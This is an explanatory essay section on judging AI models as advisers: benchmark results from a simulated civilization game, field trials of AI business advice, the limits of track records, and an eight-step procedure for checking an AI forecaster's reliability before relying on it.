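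### Scoring advice by its results

In a simulated world, researchers can measure whether advice helps, as Li and colleagues did with CivWorldBench. A language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, controlled one civilization and wrote a plan. It then revised the plan either alone or after advice from one of four models. The researchers ran each plan four times for 20 turns and compared the civilization's final scores across 36 worlds.

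| Adviser | Forecasting | Inferring traits and rules | Predicting interventions | Gain over revising alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 26% | 19% | +1.40 (−0.26 to 3.00) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 20% | 38% | +1.28 (−0.47 to 3.11) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24% | 12% | 20% | +0.19 (−1.38 to 1.69) |
| Kimi K3 | 37% | 3% | 27% | −0.66 (−2.70 to 1.33) |

The percentages give each model's performance relative to an estimated ceiling. Kimi K3 was the best forecaster of the four but the worst adviser. As an adviser, it trailed Opus 5 by 1.94 points (0.55 to 3.54), a larger gap than chance would easily produce. However, no adviser's gain over revising alone is clearly different from zero.

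Li and colleagues conclude that advisers that give more useful advice are also better at inferring hidden traits and predicting interventions. The table supports only the link with inference. The four advisers rank in the same order by inference as by gain, but Sol gave the most useful advice and had the lowest score on interventions. Two unrelated rankings of four advisers would match exactly one time in 24, and the researchers compared several abilities, which made a chance match more likely. The result is a reason not to choose an adviser by its forecasting score alone, but it is only weak evidence for choosing one by its inference score instead.

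The advisers were better at suggesting plans than at picking them. When the researchers used trial runs to choose the best of all six plans and tested it on further runs, it scored 2.36 points more than the best of the player's own two. Part of this gain may come from having more plans to choose from. When the researchers used forecasts to choose instead, none of the four advisers' forecasts led to a clear gain. In longer games of 150 turns, the average score rose from about 157 by 6.5 points with advice from Flash-Next and by 3.3 points with advice from Kimi K3, but both intervals include zero.

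Two cases, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, show what made advice good or bad. In one, the player had given up two undefended cities because it estimated a 100% chance of losing them. Opus 5 pointed out that this was the chance of losing them *if* the enemy attacked, and advised buying one more defender for the city in most danger. The civilization kept 3.75 cities on average instead of 1.75. The advice was useful even though Opus 5 had forecast poorly, predicting a score of about 155 under the original plan when the actual scores were between 83 and 111.

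In the other case, Sol put the risk of losing any city at 7% but still recommended higher taxes and more defences. No city fell with or without these precautions, and they lowered the score by eight points. Even if they had removed the whole risk, they would have been worth eight points only if losing a city lowered the score by more than 8/0.07 = 114 points. The civilization's total score, including all eight cities, was about 180, so Sol's recommendation did not follow from its own forecast. Similarly, the models that Sobotka and colleagues tested in games acted in ways that did not match their beliefs.

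Real-world tests are rarer and older. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a randomized trial in which Kenyan business owners received advice from GPT-4. The trial had 640 participants and ran from May to November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The researchers found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the advice, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they carried out. Current models are far better than GPT-4, but their users still have to choose among suggestions.

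Good advice can also make decisions worse by discouraging people from investigating. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) derives this from a mathematical model in which people weigh the cost of gathering information. Suppose a minister has even odds of being right, a wrong decision costs 20, and a full investigation costs 6. Without advice she expects to lose 10, so she investigates and decides correctly. With advice that is right 75% of the time, she expects to lose 5, which is less than the investigation would cost, so she skips it and is wrong a quarter of the time. Her choice is sensible given her own costs, but people who are affected by her decisions and don't pay for the investigation are worse off.

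### The case for relying on the track record alone

Some would judge models only by their results, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, tests of mechanism are noisy, and nobody requires human advisers to show how their brains work. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, observes that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves, and that we can check their justifications against whether their predictions come true.

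In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models and people to rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter while fundraising was still open. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the amounts raised, and it put about 79% of project pairs in the right order. The human evaluators, who included 346 managers and three trained investors, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45.

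This kind of record is nearly all that matters to an investor choosing among such projects, because a small investment hardly changes which project succeeds. The same is true for a government deciding whether to evacuate its embassy before a possible coup, because evacuation protects the staff whether or not anyone has modelled the plotters correctly.

It does not hold for sanctions, threats or concessions, whose purpose is to change what someone else does. In these cases, the record covers events under the policies governments chose, while the advice concerns what would happen under a different policy. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) adds that past competence does not guarantee future reliability, and that the accuracy gains it reports are not evidence of better decisions.

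Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, but they rely on trials in which researchers decided who received the drug. An AI adviser with a comparable track record on interventions, involving opponents and choices like the client's, would deserve trust without any further insight into how it works. Vivalt's study goes some way towards providing such a record for economic programmes. Nothing similar exists for conflicts between governments, because governments don't issue ultimatums at random, so tests of how the adviser works have to provide some of the missing evidence.

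### What each mechanism is good for

Recalling outcomes inflates a model's scores on old questions but can't help with decisions about the future, whose outcomes aren't yet known. The other four mechanisms all have uses.

| Mechanism | Where to rely on it | Where it fails | How the failure shows | What to ask the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Frequent events under stable rules | Rare events and changed rules | The forecast stays the same when a new rule blocks the usual outcome | Which past cases did you count, and what would make this one different? |
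| Surface cues | Learning what the press expects | Slanted or repetitive news | The forecast follows the number or tone of articles | What would you forecast from the other side's press? |
| Causal regularities without agents | Prices, supplies and epidemics over short periods | Trends that someone has the power and a reason to stop | The forecast extends growth past the point where people would step in | Who could stop this, and when would they want to? |
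| Actor model | New situations with a few decision-makers whose aims are well documented | Bluffing, hidden aims and many interacting actors | The advice flips when one uncertain motive changes | What other motive fits the same facts, and what would it lead to? |

A base rate from few cases is also less certain than it looks. If two of ten threats were followed by attacks, the base rate is 20%, but the usual 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. If an event has never happened in 30 comparable cases, its true rate could still be nearly 10%.

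Bluffs mislead forecasters that rely on surface cues, but also those that model actors carelessly, as Opus 4.6 did with the Nigerian lecturers' strike. It helps to ask how often a leader who was bluffing would make the same threat. Suppose that 20% of leaders in this position are serious, and that all of them would issue an ultimatum. If half of the bluffers would too, an ultimatum raises the probability that the leader is serious from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%. If all of the bluffers would, the probability stays at 20%, however dramatic the wording.

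Slanted news is harder to guard against within the model, because a single misleading article tends to shift even large models' forecasts. The user has to vary the articles and check how the forecast changes.

### A procedure for users

The following steps start with the cheapest and suit anyone who can send a system repeated prompts.

1. **Ask whether your action can change the event.** If it can't, as with the embassy, you need only an ordinary forecast and the second step. If it can, go through all of them.
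2. **Check the record.** Take questions similar to yours that resolved after the model's training ended, and compare its scores with base rates for each class of event and with market prices. If it loses to the base rates, use those instead. If it beats them, you can use it to watch a situation and to prepare for events you do not influence.
3. **Measure noise and consistency.** Ask for the risk under each option at least ten times, and also for the overall risk and for the opposite outcome. With only three runs, chance alone could produce the ten-point difference on which the concession depends. If the difference between the options is within the noise, or the forecasts contradict each other, the system has given you no reason to prefer either option.
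4. **Change the evidence.** Remove the articles that bear on the rival's motives. Then restore them and add several that repeat known facts in an alarmed tone. If the tone moves the forecast more than the motives do, let the system collect evidence and leave the judgment to people.
5. **Change the case.** Add a rule that binds the rival or an incentive that pulls its leaders the other way, in wording that does not hint at the answer. A forecast that stays put or moves the wrong way is fit only for stable situations. If it moves correctly in most of a few dozen such cases, you can treat the system's conditional forecasts as one opinion among several.
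6. **Test it on known effects.** Find policy changes or experiments whose results appeared after the model's training, and compare its predictions with a forecast of no effect. If it beats that forecast, you can put its numbers into a calculation of costs. If it gets only the directions right, as most models did in CivWorldBench, use it to list likely reactions and take the sizes from elsewhere.
7. **Try a second actor model.** Have people who know the rival write two plausible accounts of its aims, then obtain forecasts under each and work out the costs. If both favour the same option, the advice does not depend on which account is right. If they disagree, look for the fact that would separate them, or choose a step that you can reverse. The people who write the accounts also gain something from the work, since Harford argues that the process of forecasting often has a value beyond the number.
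8. **Keep a record.** Before each decision, write down the forecasts for every option, and afterwards score the one for the option you chose. The others will never receive a score, so the record will say least about the options you tend to reject.
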